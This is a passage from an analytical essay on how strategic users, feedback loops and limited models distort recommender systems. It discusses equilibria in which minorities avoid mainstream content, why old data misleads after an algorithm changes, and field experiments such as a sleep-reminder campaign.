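Haupt and colleagues draw three lessons from the example: majority members do not distort what they watch, minority members watch too much of their own group's content, and minority members avoid mainstream content. Only the third lesson still holds after the correction.

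The corrected version works only if the recommender breaks a tie in favour of majority content. Majority members watch everything in both categories, so the recommender estimates that they like mainstream content as much as majority content. If it chose mainstream content for them, minority members would have no reason to avoid the mainstream. The tie arises only when the future weight is about 1.95 or more, which is high enough for majority members to watch all mainstream content. For future weights from about 1.74 to 1.95, the bad equilibrium exists without a tie. At 1.9, for example, the majority's best plan is about (1, 0.93, 0), the recommender strictly favours majority content for these users, and the minority still does best by avoiding the mainstream.

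### Why the records do not reveal the mistake

In the bad equilibrium, the recommender estimates that minority members like no mainstream content, when they actually like 90% of it. It therefore treats interest in mainstream content as a sign that a user belongs to the majority. This gives minority members good reason to avoid mainstream content, and their avoidance produces the data that led to the recommender's estimate.

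The mistake matters most for the 62% of users who leave an empty record. For such a user, mainstream content is worth 0.9 on average and minority content only 0.49. The recommender values mainstream content at 0.46 because it estimates the minority's taste for that content at zero. More users would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be zero.

In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe the general problem of models that influence the data used to judge them. They call a model stable if no other model would do better on the data its use produces. Optimality is a higher standard, which a model meets if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data from its own use. A company can test for stability by collecting new data, refitting the model and checking whether the new version does any better. Testing for optimality is harder because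 current data generally don't show how people would behave under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. In the two-group example, both equilibria would pass the test for stability, although users in one of them get about a third more points.

This recommender already experiments, but it doesn't discover its mistake. Its cold start offers mainstream content to every new user, and minority members turn it down every time. Economists had long known that people can hold on to false beliefs when testing them would mean giving up too much. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, explain how false beliefs can survive any amount of experimentation when people consider only a limited set of explanations, none of which is true. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each person acts on whichever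 of these explanations best fits the observed results, and those results depend in turn on how people act.

One of their examples is an instructor who praises students after good performances and criticises them after bad ones. Each performance is an independent random draw, so an unusually good one tends to be followed by a worse one, and an unusually bad one by a better one. The instructor does not allow for this and concludes that criticism improves performance and praise harms it. A naive recommender makes a similar mistake by considering only explanations in which users are myopic. It is worse off in one respect, because its false explanation fits the counts perfectly.

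Feedback between a model and its data does not always hide the truth. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a platform that repeatedly trains its model on new data. Suppose that people's average watch time for a video is

αf + βh

where f is the video's quality, h is the watch time that the model predicted, and α and β are the strengths of the two influences. A high prediction raises watch time because the platform then displays the video more prominently. If β is between 0 and 1, the predictions settle at αf/(1 − β). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, videos of quality 10 and 6 end up with predictions of 20 and 12. Both numbers are too high, but the better video still ranks first. Hardt also proves that retraining can recover the relative quality of videos when feedback is much stronger, provided that the company penalises large predictions enough.

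This result is less reassuring when feedback affects some videos more than others. If β were 0.8 for the second video, its prediction would settle at 30, above the prediction for the first. Strategic avoidance is a more extreme case. The recommender in the two-group example correctly estimates how much the minority likes minority content, but the minority's count for mainstream content is always zero, so no rescaling can recover their taste of 0.9 for it.

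The model probably exaggerates how long a system would keep recommending opera to majority members who had watched nothing. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that real systems keep learning after the cold start. These users would skip all the opera, and a real system would soon try something else. The false belief that minority users dislike mainstream content could last longer, because the system has no reason to offer it to them, and they may keep skipping it for as long as they think that watching it counts against them.

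### Who loses

In the corrected example, the majority loses more than the minority, even though Haupt and colleagues present the problem mainly as one of unfairness to minorities. Compared with the truthful equilibrium, majority members lose 0.92 points, while minority members lose 0.30, which is the value of the mainstream content they avoid. After the cold start, 73% of all users receive minority content, but only 45% of users belong to the minority.

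This is unusual, because a recommender that has little information about its users normally falls back on what most people like. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) examines when that happens, using a simpler model with two groups and no mainstream content. The algorithm is meant to serve each user their own group's content, but has only a noisy measurement of which group they belong to. The minority never does better than the majority if the measurement is equally unreliable for both groups, but it can if the measurement is more reliable for the minority. In that case, with a minority of 45%, the algorithm could serve every minority member correctly and as few as 18% of the majority.

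The two-group example produces an imbalance of this kind. Minority members avoid the mainstream, which ensures that the recommender never misclassifies them. Majority members cannot prevent misclassification, because half of them end up with empty records by chance, and the recommender treats an empty record as a sign of minority membership. Haupt takes the errors as given, but Haupt's doctoral thesis, *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences* (2025), suggests that users' own efforts to be understood could cause such differences between groups.

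The majority's loss is large only because the cold start is so short. If the cold start were four times as long and the future weight rose from 2 to 8, the future would still count for twice as much as the cold start. Minority members would still avoid mainstream content, but majority members would now be truthful, and the recommender would misclassify only 8% of them because few people would leave an empty record.

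| Loss compared with the truthful equilibrium | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Original cold start | 12.5% | 37% |
| Cold start four times as long | 12.5% | 4% |

Haupt and colleagues' concern about minorities therefore applies to a platform that gathers a moderate amount of evidence before settling on what to recommend. If the cold start were six times as long, with the future weight again rising in proportion, the bad equilibrium would disappear, because almost every minority member would have watched some minority content by the end of it and could watch mainstream content with little risk.

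### Whether avoidance harms others in the same group

When most opera lovers avoid cat videos, one who watches them looks like a football fan to the recommender. In the main example, a truthful member of the minority gets 2.05 points if the other members avoid mainstream content and 2.40 if they don't.

In Theorem 3.4, Haupt and colleagues make a more general claim about populations with two kinds of users. They consider a group that distorts its consumption, and claim that if one member kept the same plan while all the others became truthful and the recommender adjusted its rule, that member would be at least as well off as before. They reason that distortion makes the group look more extreme than it is, so the recommender fails to recognise members with more ordinary records. The claim only just holds in the main example, where a minority member who avoids the mainstream gets 2.10 points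 either way.

The claim does not hold in general, because its proof does not account for empty records. When minority members avoid mainstream content, they consume less, so more of their records are empty. This strengthens the case for recommending the minority's favourite content to people who have watched nothing. If the other members became truthful, this advantage could disappear.

Suppose both groups liked only half of mainstream content, so their tastes were (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.9). Let the minority be 48% of users and the future weight 1.64. There is again a naive equilibrium in which minority members avoid mainstream content and the recommender serves minority content to users with empty records, which gives each minority member 1.78 points. If all the other minority members became truthful, the recommender would start to serve majority content to users with empty records.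 A member who still avoided mainstream content would then get only 0.68 points.

The same numbers also allow another naive equilibrium, in which minority members watch mainstream content according to their true tastes but watch all minority content, including the tenth they dislike. So the stereotyped behaviour that Haupt and colleagues describe can occur in their model, though it does not occur in their own example. In this equilibrium, minority members get 0.85 points each, less than half of what they get by avoiding the mainstream, while the majority gets 2.14 points instead of 1.15.

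Avoiding mainstream content can harm a group or protect it. In the main example, minority members' avoidance creates the danger they are trying to escape, because a better-informed recommender would give them cat videos they like. When mainstream content is less popular, the recommender serves majority content to anyone it is unsure about. Avoidance may then help minority members if the recommender treats an empty record as a sign that a user belongs to the minority.

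### How easily the bad equilibrium breaks down

The bad equilibrium in the main example exists only if the minority makes up at least about 43.5% of users. If the minority is smaller, too few of the empty records come from its members, so the recommender gives users with empty records majority content, and avoiding the mainstream brings no benefit. With the longer cold start, the minimum falls to about 23%, because majority members rarely leave an empty record, which makes an empty record stronger evidence that a user belongs to the minority. A minority of 5% would be too small for this equilibrium in both versions.

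Haupt and colleagues also assume that everyone with the same tastes follows the same plan. Suppose instead that some minority members are myopic and watch the mainstream content they like. The recommender will then see records that combine mainstream and minority content, and infer that some users enjoy both. If about one in ten minority members is myopic, and the future weight is 1.9 to avoid the tie, the recommender does better by giving mainstream content to users who have watched only mainstream content. The other minority members then no longer need to avoid it. In the surveys of real users, far more than a tenth of people described no attempt to steer their feeds. A bad equilibrium as complete as the one in the example therefore seems unlikely when mainstream content is this popular, unless the minority is unusually strategic.

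It is also unclear whether users reason this way at all. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users will not behave strategically and will rarely consider the system's true equilibrium. The disagreement is partly over what "strategic" means, since the same paper suggests that planning around a fixed rule need not count as strategic if the user trusts the system to act in their interest. Users in Haupt and colleagues' model plan around a fixed rule, which they have to know or guess, but they don't have to work out why the recommender adopted it.

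A platform whose first users were truthful would begin in the good equilibrium, and nobody would have a reason to change. The bad equilibrium requires minority members to believe from early on that watching mainstream content will make them look like the majority. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if people who learn from experience settle into a pattern of behaviour, that pattern is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But there is more than one such equilibrium here, and the result does not determine which of them people will reach.

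## Why old data misleads when the algorithm changes

Companies often change their recommendation algorithms and want to know beforehand how users will respond. The cheapest way to find out is to consult old records. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers now mostly evaluate recommenders this way, assuming that past interactions are a meaningful guide to preferences. Strategic users undermine this assumption because they chose their past behaviour to suit the old algorithm. Cen and colleagues analyse this problem in their 2023 paper, using the theory of user behaviour that they later tested in the music experiment.

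### A platform with a fixed set of user models

Their theory describes a game with many rounds. In each round the platform recommends an item, the user responds, and both receive a payoff. The platform has a fixed set of user models, each of which gives the probability of every response to every item. It starts by treating every model as possible and updates by Bayes' rule. After each response, it multiplies each model's probability by the probability that the model gave to that response, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one model gave a click a probability of 0.8 and another gave it 0.2, a click multiplies the odds of the first model against the second by four.

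In simple cases, the platform eventually settles on the user model closest to the behaviour it observes. A model is close if it seldom gives a low probability to what the user actually does. The exact measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of

log( q(B|Z) / q̂(B|Z) )

over the items recommended and the user's responses. Here q(B|Z) is the user's true probability of responding to item Z with behaviour B, and q̂(B|Z) is the probability in the model. The divergence is 0 for a perfect model and infinite if the user does something that the model treats as impossible.

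None of the platform's user models lets behaviour depend on the algorithm, so the platform is a naive recommender. A strategic user knows the algorithm and the set of models, and chooses the behaviour that will produce the best feed once the platform has settled.

### A horror fan who likes one comedy

Cen and colleagues illustrate the game with five horror films and five comedies. As before, the user gains 1 point by clicking on a film they like and loses 1 by clicking on one they dislike. The platform gets 1 point for any click. It models three types of user: a horror fan, a comedy fan and someone who clicks on anything. To put numbers on this, suppose fans click on 80% of films in their own genre and none in the other, while the third type clicks on 80% of all films. The platform recommends films in proportion to the clicks it expects, except for 1% of recommendations, which it makes at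 random.

The user likes four of the horror films and one comedy. If they click truthfully, their first click on the comedy rules out the horror-fan model, and the platform classifies them as someone who clicks on anything. It then recommends both genres equally. The user likes half of these films and gets 1/2 point per film.

If the user ignores the comedy, the platform never sees a click outside horror. Each ignored comedy multiplies the odds of the horror-fan model over the third model by five, because a horror fan would always ignore it and the third type would ignore it only 20% of the time. The feed becomes almost entirely horror, which is worth about 4/5 of a point per film. The table gives the divergence of each model from the user's behaviour when the platform recommends all ten films equally often.

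| User's behaviour | Horror fan | Comedy fan | Clicks on anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on all five liked films | infinite | infinite | 0.92 |
| Ignores the liked comedy | 0.25 | infinite | 1.05 |

This user has to ignore the comedy only because the horror-fan model gives clicks on comedies zero probability. If that probability were 1%, the model would fit a truthful user better than the third model does, and the user would get the horror feed even after clicking on the comedy. Someone who liked two of the comedies would still have a reason to ignore them.

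### When strategic behaviour helps the platform

The platform also gains when the user ignores the comedy, because the share of recommendations clicked rises from 50% to about 80%. Cen and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the platform never does worse with a strategic user than with a myopic one while the algorithm stays the same. A myopic user clicks only on liked films, so the user's points equal the platform's. A strategic user gets at least as many points as a myopic one, and the platform gets at least as many as the user, because it also profits from clicks on disliked films.

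The argument works because both the platform and the user benefit from clicks on films the user likes. More generally, strategic behaviour can't hurt the platform if its payoff is identical to the user's, and it may help if their payoffs are similar enough. Cen and colleagues describe this as a kind of coordination, in which users who understand an algorithm make up for its crude model of them.

Users may also want something that leaves the platform with fewer clicks. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates users whose opinions can drift towards what the platform recommends when they click. With the platform's policy fixed, both its payoff and the drift in users' opinions are greatest when users keep clicking at a constant rate and smallest when they stop clicking altogether.

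### Demoting toxic films

Now suppose the user likes a second comedy but still ignores all comedies to get the horror feed. The company considers a new algorithm that recommends toxic films only a hundredth as often, relative to the others. The toxic films happen to be the four horror films the user likes and the three comedies they dislike.

The platform models the user as a horror fan who clicks on 80% of horror films, whichever they are. It predicts that the new algorithm would lower clicks slightly, from 79.6% to 79.2% of recommendations, because demoting most of the horror films leaves more room for comedies. But under the new algorithm, a horror feed would be almost entirely the one horror film the user dislikes, and a comedy feed almost entirely the two comedies they like. A strategic user would therefore click only on comedies, the platform would come to model them as a comedy fan,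 and clicks would rise to 98%.

Cen and colleagues prove that examples like this exist for any division of the films into two groups of at least four. The platform predicts its payoff under the current algorithm perfectly, so it has no warning that its prediction for the new one is wrong. The predicted loss in this example is tiny, and a company that cared about toxicity might accept it, but the larger error is the missed gain.

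A cautious trial could also mislead the company. The next table shows the share of each feed that the user likes, leaving out the 1% of random recommendations.

| How often toxic films appear, relative to before | Horror feed | Comedy feed |
|---|---|---|
| As often | 80% | 40% |
| Half as often | 67% | 57% |
| 41% as often | 62% | 62% |
| A tenth as often | 29% | 87% |
| A hundredth as often | 4% | 99% |

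The user chooses whichever feed is better. As the demotion gets stronger, clicks fall from 80% to 62% and then rise again. They exceed 80% only once toxic films appear less than a sixth as often as before. A company that began with a mild demotion would lose clicks and might not try a stronger one.

Predictions that engagement will fall may well be right. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, reports a field experiment that hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. It involved 742 users, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. However, the researchers hid the content with a browser extension, which did not change how the platforms learned from users. Strategic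 users had no new algorithm to respond to, so the experiment does not directly test the theory.

### How general the failure is

The wrong prediction in the film example comes partly from the crude user models, which treat all horror films as identical. Even with a myopic user, the platform would predict that the strong demotion makes no difference, when clicks would rise from 60% to 66%.

Proposition 6.13 in the paper removes this excuse. It gives the platform so many user models that one of them comes very close to any possible behaviour. Even then, given some technical conditions, there is always some kind of user and some almost identical new algorithm for which the platform's prediction is wrong by at least about

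√(g² − 4(v₁ − v₀))

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The gap g is the difference between the highest and lowest average payoffs the platform could get from users who behave exactly like one of its models. The limits v₁ and v₀ are the upper and lower bounds, across all users and feeds, on the variance of the payoff from one recommendation to the next. If g is 0.6 and the variance is always between 0.05 and 0.10, the error is at least about 0.4. If the variance is always the same, the error is about g, the largest it could be.

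The proof constructs a user whose payoff is (V − c)², where V is the platform's payoff and c is a number in the middle of V's range. This user wants the platform to do either very well or very badly. For a suitable c, the two extremes are almost equally attractive, so a tiny change in the algorithm can make the user switch from one to the other. This example proves that no general guarantee is possible, but probably few real people have such tastes.

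The bound is also uninformative for a platform that only counts clicks. The variance is 0 if a user never clicks and 1/4 if they click at random half the time, so 4(v₁ − v₀) is at least 1. Since g² is at most 1, the formula gives no positive error. The bound can be informative only when the platform's payoff depends partly on which items it shows, not just on how users respond.

In the film example, small changes to the algorithm do not cause sudden jumps in the platform's payoff, because the user switches from horror to comedy at the point where both feeds would produce clicks on 62% of recommendations. The payoff can jump only when a user is indifferent between two feeds that are worth very different amounts to the platform. Large errors from small changes are therefore a greater concern where the interests of users and the platform diverge. Even where those interests align, old data can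 mislead the platform after a large change.

### When richer user models lower payoffs

Proposition 6.14 shows that adding more user models to solve the problem can backfire, because the company may remove the misunderstanding that a strategic user was relying on.

Suppose the user likes three of the horror films and one comedy, and the original models now assume that users click on 99% of the films that interest them. The user again gets a horror feed by ignoring the comedy, and clicks on 60% of the films in that feed. The company then adds a fourth model, of someone who clicks on half of everything. A horror fan would hardly ever ignore two horror films out of five, so the new model fits this user better. If the company shows all ten films equally often, each round of ten multiplies the odds of the new model over the horror-fan model by about ten.

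To keep the horror feed, the user would now have to click on most of the horror films they dislike, which isn't worth it to them. They are better off clicking truthfully and accepting a mixed feed. The platform's clicks fall from 60% to 40%, even though its new model describes the user's old behaviour more accurately.

The result depends on which model the company adds. If it had added a model of someone who clicks on exactly the four films this user likes, it would have recommended almost nothing else, and the user could have clicked truthfully on nearly every recommendation. Cen and colleagues prove only that harmful additions exist, and they call the example in their general proof "rather contrived". That example is less plausible than their underlying point, which is that partly improving a platform's understanding of its users can leave them with worse ways to get what they want.

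### Why myopic users are easier to predict

Myopic users behave the same way under every algorithm, so an accurate description of their behaviour stays accurate when the algorithm changes. Proposition 6.15 limits the platform's error with such users to

√ε × (2L + 1) × √b

where ε measures how coarse the set of user models is, L is how sharply recommendations respond to the platform's beliefs, and b is the number of possible responses. With ε = 0.0001, L = 1 and two responses, the error is at most about 0.04. The guarantee is mainly theoretical, because even ten films would require an astronomical number of user models at that level of detail.

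The claim that richer models never hurt when users are myopic is weaker. Cen and colleagues derive it directly from an assumption that a platform can't lose by adding models when behaviour stays fixed, and the film example violates this assumption. If the platform had only the horror-fan model, it would always recommend horror, and the original user would click on 80% of it even if they were myopic. If the platform then added the model of someone who clicks on anything, the user's click on a comedy would lead to a mixed feed, and clicks would fall to 50%. A richer set of models can therefore do harm even when users aren't strategic.

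### Predicting and testing a change in practice

Engineers have standard ways to adjust old records when a new algorithm will show different items. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) lists inverse propensity weighting among them. If the new algorithm would show a film twice as often, this method counts each recorded response to that film twice. It corrects for a change in what people see, but assumes that they will respond to each item as before. If a strategic user has ignored every comedy, the method will predict that the user clicks on no comedies under the new algorithm, whatever weights it uses.

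The table applies several methods to the strong demotion of toxic films.

| Basis for the estimate | Clicks per recommendation |
|---|---|
| Current algorithm | 80% |
| Prediction from the horror-fan model | 79% |
| Old records, reweighted | 4% |
| Live test before the user notices the change | 4% |
| Live test after the user returns to truthful clicks | 66% |
| Long run, if the platform relearns the user's tastes from scratch | 98% |

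The last two rows differ because the user's past clicks on horror have permanently ruled out the comedy-fan model. If the platform keeps its old beliefs, the user's best option is to click truthfully and get a mixed feed, which makes the new algorithm worse than the old one. Cen and colleagues compare only the outcomes that algorithms settle on when the platform starts with every user model still possible. This simplifies the mathematics but leaves out a period of adjustment that may be long for people with years of history. They also assume that users know the algorithm, but a user who never noticed the change would end up liking 4% of their feed.

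Field evidence confirms that response rates can change with the algorithm, but it does not show that strategy is the cause. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) studies an Indian platform that replaced personalised recommendations with random ones for some users. Those who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw 49% fewer of them, but those most interested in toxic posts shared only 34% fewer. If these are largely the same people, they shared about 30% more often per toxic post they saw, so a forecast based on their old sharing rate would have overestimated the drop in sharing.

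*Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution for decisions such as bank loans. Two applicants may start with different finances and adjust them until their applications look the same. A bank that sees only the final applications can't tell how each person would respond to another lending policy. In the proposed scheme, the bank records people's original circumstances before telling them anything about its policy. It then gives those it rejects at least two suggested changes, with the chance of approval for each.

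Applicants' choices show how hard they find it to adapt. Suppose an applicant has a 30% chance of approval with no change, 60% after a small change and 90% after one that takes three times the effort. If c is the effort the small change takes this person, measured on the same scale as the chance of approval, their options are worth 0.3, 0.6 − c and 0.9 − 3c. If they choose the small change, c must be between 0.15 and 0.3. From many such choices, the bank can estimate how this effort varies among applicants and predict their responses to a policy it has never used.

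The method requires the bank to know the relative effort of different changes, and it assumes that people consider only the suggested ones and that the effort required of them follows a particular statistical distribution. A recommender would also need records of behaviour from before users began to adapt, but people arrive with theories they have formed on other platforms.

Live experiments, in which a company gives the new algorithm to a random group of users, avoid some of these problems. But in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), two employees of the games company Roblox, argue that such tests tend to favour the existing algorithm because it still shapes most of the training data and the behaviour of users and creators. They describe a new thumbnail format that launched in two phases. It had no significant effect in the tests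 before each phase but produced gains after both. Changes to ranking algorithms also did better after launch than in tests. The paper gives no figures for these cases and attributes the gains to creators and algorithms adapting, not to strategic users. Its proposed remedies include training each version only on data from its own users, which is expensive, and checking whether the measured effect grows as the company extends the new version to half of all users.

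Expectations about an intervention's effects can be badly wrong even without strategic users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, sleep reminders meant to curb late-night use raised it by 14.75% during the campaign week.

Simulated users are another option, and *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin* proposes a simulated platform because a new policy changes the process that generates the data. *UserArena* (2026) compares simulators of online shoppers with a real experiment on two ranking algorithms. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real difference in click rates, several others reproduced less than a third, and two general-purpose language models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated it. This was a single comparison, and a simulator could match it without capturing strategic behaviour. A simulator built from old records could also inherit their distortions,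 and would then treat the horror fan as someone who dislikes comedies.

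## How feeds stay narrow

When old records are unreliable, a company can try to learn what people like by showing them unfamiliar content. But strategic users may skip that content too, because they fear getting too much of it. Feeds can also stay narrow for reasons unrelated to strategy. The software may rarely show anything unfamiliar, or it may have too little data to recognise what small groups like.

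### How holding back narrows a feed

Suppose a user likes 80% of football videos and 80% of cooking videos, and their feed starts with equal amounts of each. The system sets each day's mix in proportion to what the user watched the day before. The user watches every football video they like but only half of the cooking videos they like, because they worry that cooking will take over their feed. Cooking falls from 50% of the feed on the first day to 33% on the second, 20% on the third and 11% on the fourth.

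At that point the user may stop worrying and watch all the cooking videos they like. But they now watch 80% of both cooking and football videos, so the feed stays at 11% cooking. Anyone who looked only at the later records would see a feed that is mostly football and no sign of restraint.

A better rule would compare how often the user watches each kind of video when the system offers it. Cooking would then settle at a third of the feed while the user held back, and return to half afterwards. In this example, the user's restraint does lasting damage only if the system treats content it rarely showed as content the user rarely wanted.

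There is some evidence that people hold back in this way. In the survey mentioned earlier, a few TikTok users said they avoid things they like so as not to clog their feeds. But the survey did not track what TikTok then recommended to them, so it could not show whether holding back narrowed their feeds.

### How a limited system drops a minority's tastes

Fedorova and colleagues show that a feed can fail a minority even when everyone is truthful. They model systems that use some people's ratings to predict other people's, where a rating is any measure of interest, such as likes or viewing time.

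The following example, adapted from one of theirs, has 40 users who each like one kind of content.

| | Football | Pop music | Opera | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 football fans | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 pop fans | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 opera fans | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 chess fans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks such a table into separate patterns and gives each a strength, called its singular value. In this table, each group of fans forms one pattern, and its strength is the square root of the group's size. Football and pop each have a strength of 4, and opera and chess each have a strength of 2.

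The system can't learn everything, so it keeps the patterns whose strength exceeds a limit, α, and drops the rest. A high α represents a system with little time, computing power or opportunity to explore. If α is 2.4, the system keeps the football and pop patterns and estimates that opera and chess fans like nothing. All items look equally good for these fans, so it recommends the most popular one. The 32 football and pop fans get their favourites, and the other eight users get something they don't like.

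Theorem 3.1 generalises this result. It assumes that the majority and minority like none of the same items, that the weakest majority pattern is stronger than the strongest minority pattern, and that α lies between those two strengths. If everyone rates truthfully, every majority user gets their favourite item and every minority user gets an item they have no interest in. The proof relies on the two groups' patterns being entirely separate, which means that cutting off everything weaker than α removes the minority's tastes completely and leaves the majority's intact.

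Whether users count as a minority here depends on the strength of these patterns. If 20 niche interests had four fans each, those 80 fans would outnumber the 32 football and pop fans, but the system would still drop all 20 patterns.

The theorem involves no strategic behaviour, but users who understate their interests could make the problem worse. Six opera fans would form a pattern of strength 2.45, just enough for the system to keep it. If each gave opera 0.9 instead of 1 to avoid being flooded with it, the strength would fall to 2.2 and the system would drop the pattern.

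The limit α simplifies a harder problem called matrix completion, in which a system has only some of the ratings and must fill in the rest. Of the tables that match the known ratings, it looks for one with the fewest independent patterns. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with ten users and ten items, in which two users each like a single item that nobody else likes. If the system never observes those two ratings out of the 100, it can fill them in as zeros, and those two users, a fifth of the total, may get poor recommendations. Other solutions would fit equally well, so the failure is possible but not certain.

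### When the majority boosts minority content

Some users try to correct such failures together. On TikTok, for example, readers have deliberately engaged with books by authors from marginalised groups because they believed the algorithm was neglecting these authors. Fedorova and colleagues ask when such a campaign would work. In their model, some majority users rate a minority item at η, although their true interest in it is zero. The item must be the only one that its fans like.

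For a guarantee of success, η must be lower than every majority user's rating of their own favourite, or participants might start to receive the minority item themselves. The campaign must also satisfy

α² < min(s², η²c + v) − η × √n × A

where s is the strength of the weakest majority pattern, c is the number of participants and v is the sum of the squares of the real fans' ratings. The last term contains the number of popular items, n, and the highest total rating that participants give to any one of them, A.

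Suppose six football fans and six pop fans rate opera at 0.9. The right-hand side is then 13.72 − 7.64 = 6.08, just above α² = 5.76. The system now treats opera as a separate taste and recommends opera to the four opera fans. The other 32 users keep their favourites, and the chess fans still get something they don't like.

The guarantee is conservative, since a direct calculation shows that two participants from each majority group would be enough. The participants' tastes can matter more than their number. If all 12 participants were football fans, the system would treat opera as something football fans like. It would estimate opera fans' interest in football at 0.50 and in opera at 0.45, and would recommend football to them. The term with A in the formula reflects this danger, because A is large when participants have the same taste.

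Fedorova and colleagues also give an algorithm for choosing η. With 12 participants from both groups, it would set η to about 0.94. The algorithm needs seven quantities, including the system's limit α, and real campaigners could only guess at some of them. The researchers prove that small errors do no harm, but the permitted range in this example is narrow, from about 0.87 to 1.

The model also measures users' welfare only by the recommendations they receive, so it doesn't count the hours a football fan spends on opera as a loss. Under that assumption, anyone who cares even slightly about opera fans has reason to join the campaign. Real campaigns take time, and even a few minutes of unwanted opera might put many people off.

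The platform also benefits when the campaign works, if it values accurate recommendations. If it values engagement, measured as the sum of all ratings, the 12 participants raise engagement from 40 to 50.8. But engagement would rise just as much if all the participants were football fans and the campaign failed, so engagement is a poor measure of whether the campaign helped anyone.

The researchers tested the idea with data from Goodreads, a website where readers keep lists of books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 readers, then had it choose two of four young-adult books for each of another 21,310 readers. Each reader had added two of the four books to their shelf. The model chose at least one of those two for 98.8% of readers, compared with the 83% expected from random guessing.

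The model did much worse with little-known authors. The researchers picked ten such authors and tested whether the model would recommend their books over books by popular authors to readers who had shelved the little-known books. It did so in 47 of 149 cases, while guessing would have succeeded in about half. The researchers then simulated a campaign by changing the training data. They took 80% of the readers who had a very popular book among their correct recommendations, and added one of the ten target books and an older book by one of the ten authors to each reader's history. After retraining, the model recommended the little-known book in 145 of the 149 cases. Adding older books by more of the ten authors did not improve the result further.

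This supports the claim that a large campaign can get little-known books to people who like them, even where the theorem's assumptions do not hold. It is less clear whether the model learned who likes them. The main results for these books cover only readers who had shelved them, and a model that recommended them to everybody would have done just as well. Overall accuracy barely changed, but fewer than 1% of the test readers had shelved a target book. The campaign was also enormous. Fedorova and colleagues expect a smaller one to work, but the cost of retraining kept them from testing many versions.

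### A brief change with lasting effects

A system that rarely shows a kind of content learns little about who would enjoy it. The sleep-reminder experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* gives evidence of what can happen when a company interrupts this pattern.

The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly video reminders to go to bed, most of them under 30 seconds long. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the reminders' ranking scores for these users, which made the reminders more likely, but not certain, to appear. The bonus ended for each user after they received one reminder.

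The researchers analysed 100,000 users from the campaign group and 100,000 from the rest. About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. The table gives the effects during the campaign, first for everyone assigned to it and then for those who received a reminder only because of it.

| Measure | Everyone assigned | Those who received a reminder because of it |
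|---|---|---|
| Total time in the app | +2.2% | +13.5% |
| Time between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.8% | +92.9% |
| Time playing short videos | +2.7% | +16.8% |
| Time watching live streams | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Late-night use in the campaign group was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total time in the app stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, after which there was no clear difference.

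These are large effects for such a small change. An average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign altered at most one in 400 of a day's recommendations. Over its whole run, the campaign altered at most about one in 3,200, because the bonus stopped after one reminder.

The researchers argue that the recommender had been stuck in a local optimum, a state that looks best only because the system has no data on better alternatives. Their model assumes that updating a recommendation policy is costly, so the platform updates only when new evidence is strong enough. If the system underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it shows them few celebrity videos and collects too little evidence to justify a change. The reminders produced unusual evidence, which led the system to adjust.

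Changes in the feeds support this account. Across 38 kinds of content, those that had appeared more often alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain a larger share of recommendations. Games, for example, rose by about 4% relative to their earlier share, while books fell by 2.4%. If the reminders had worked only through persuasion or novelty, the effects would probably have faded sooner and stayed closer to the reminders' subject matter.

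Users watched a larger proportion of what the feed offered them after the reminders, but the increase was spread across most kinds of content and had no clear link to celebrities. If the reminders had acted as advertisements for celebrity content, the increase should have shown up in celebrity videos and related content. The researchers attribute it to better choices of videos within each kind. They can't fully rule out that the campaign made people like the platform more in general, but the lack of any effect on live streams counts against this.

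It is still surprising that one short video could nearly double someone's late-night use. The system also learns from all users' reactions together, but this would change the control group's feeds too, so the difference between the groups must come mainly from each user's own history. Perhaps the reminder led to a few related videos, and the user's reactions to those led to more. The evidence for one part of the theory is also weak, because the larger changes in celebrity content among users with moderate earlier exposure are not statistically distinguishable from the changes in other groups.

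The campaign seems to have moved recommendations towards entertainment without making them more varied overall. A recalculation from the published shares suggests that the average feed was almost exactly as concentrated across the 38 categories after the campaign as before, though individual feeds may have changed in ways that this average does not show.

The experiment measured only behaviour, so it does not show whether users were better off. The researchers interpret the extra viewing as a sign of better recommendations, but people may have enjoyed the videos and regretted the lost sleep. In the party-guest example of Kleinberg and colleagues, a guest can likewise consume more without being happier. The researchers suggest that future studies add surveys or measures of well-being.

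### Better algorithms and popularity bias

Recommenders have much more data on popular items, so they tend to recommend them too often, a problem known as popularity bias. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and four colleagues, all working at Netflix, tested whether a better algorithm reduces this bias.

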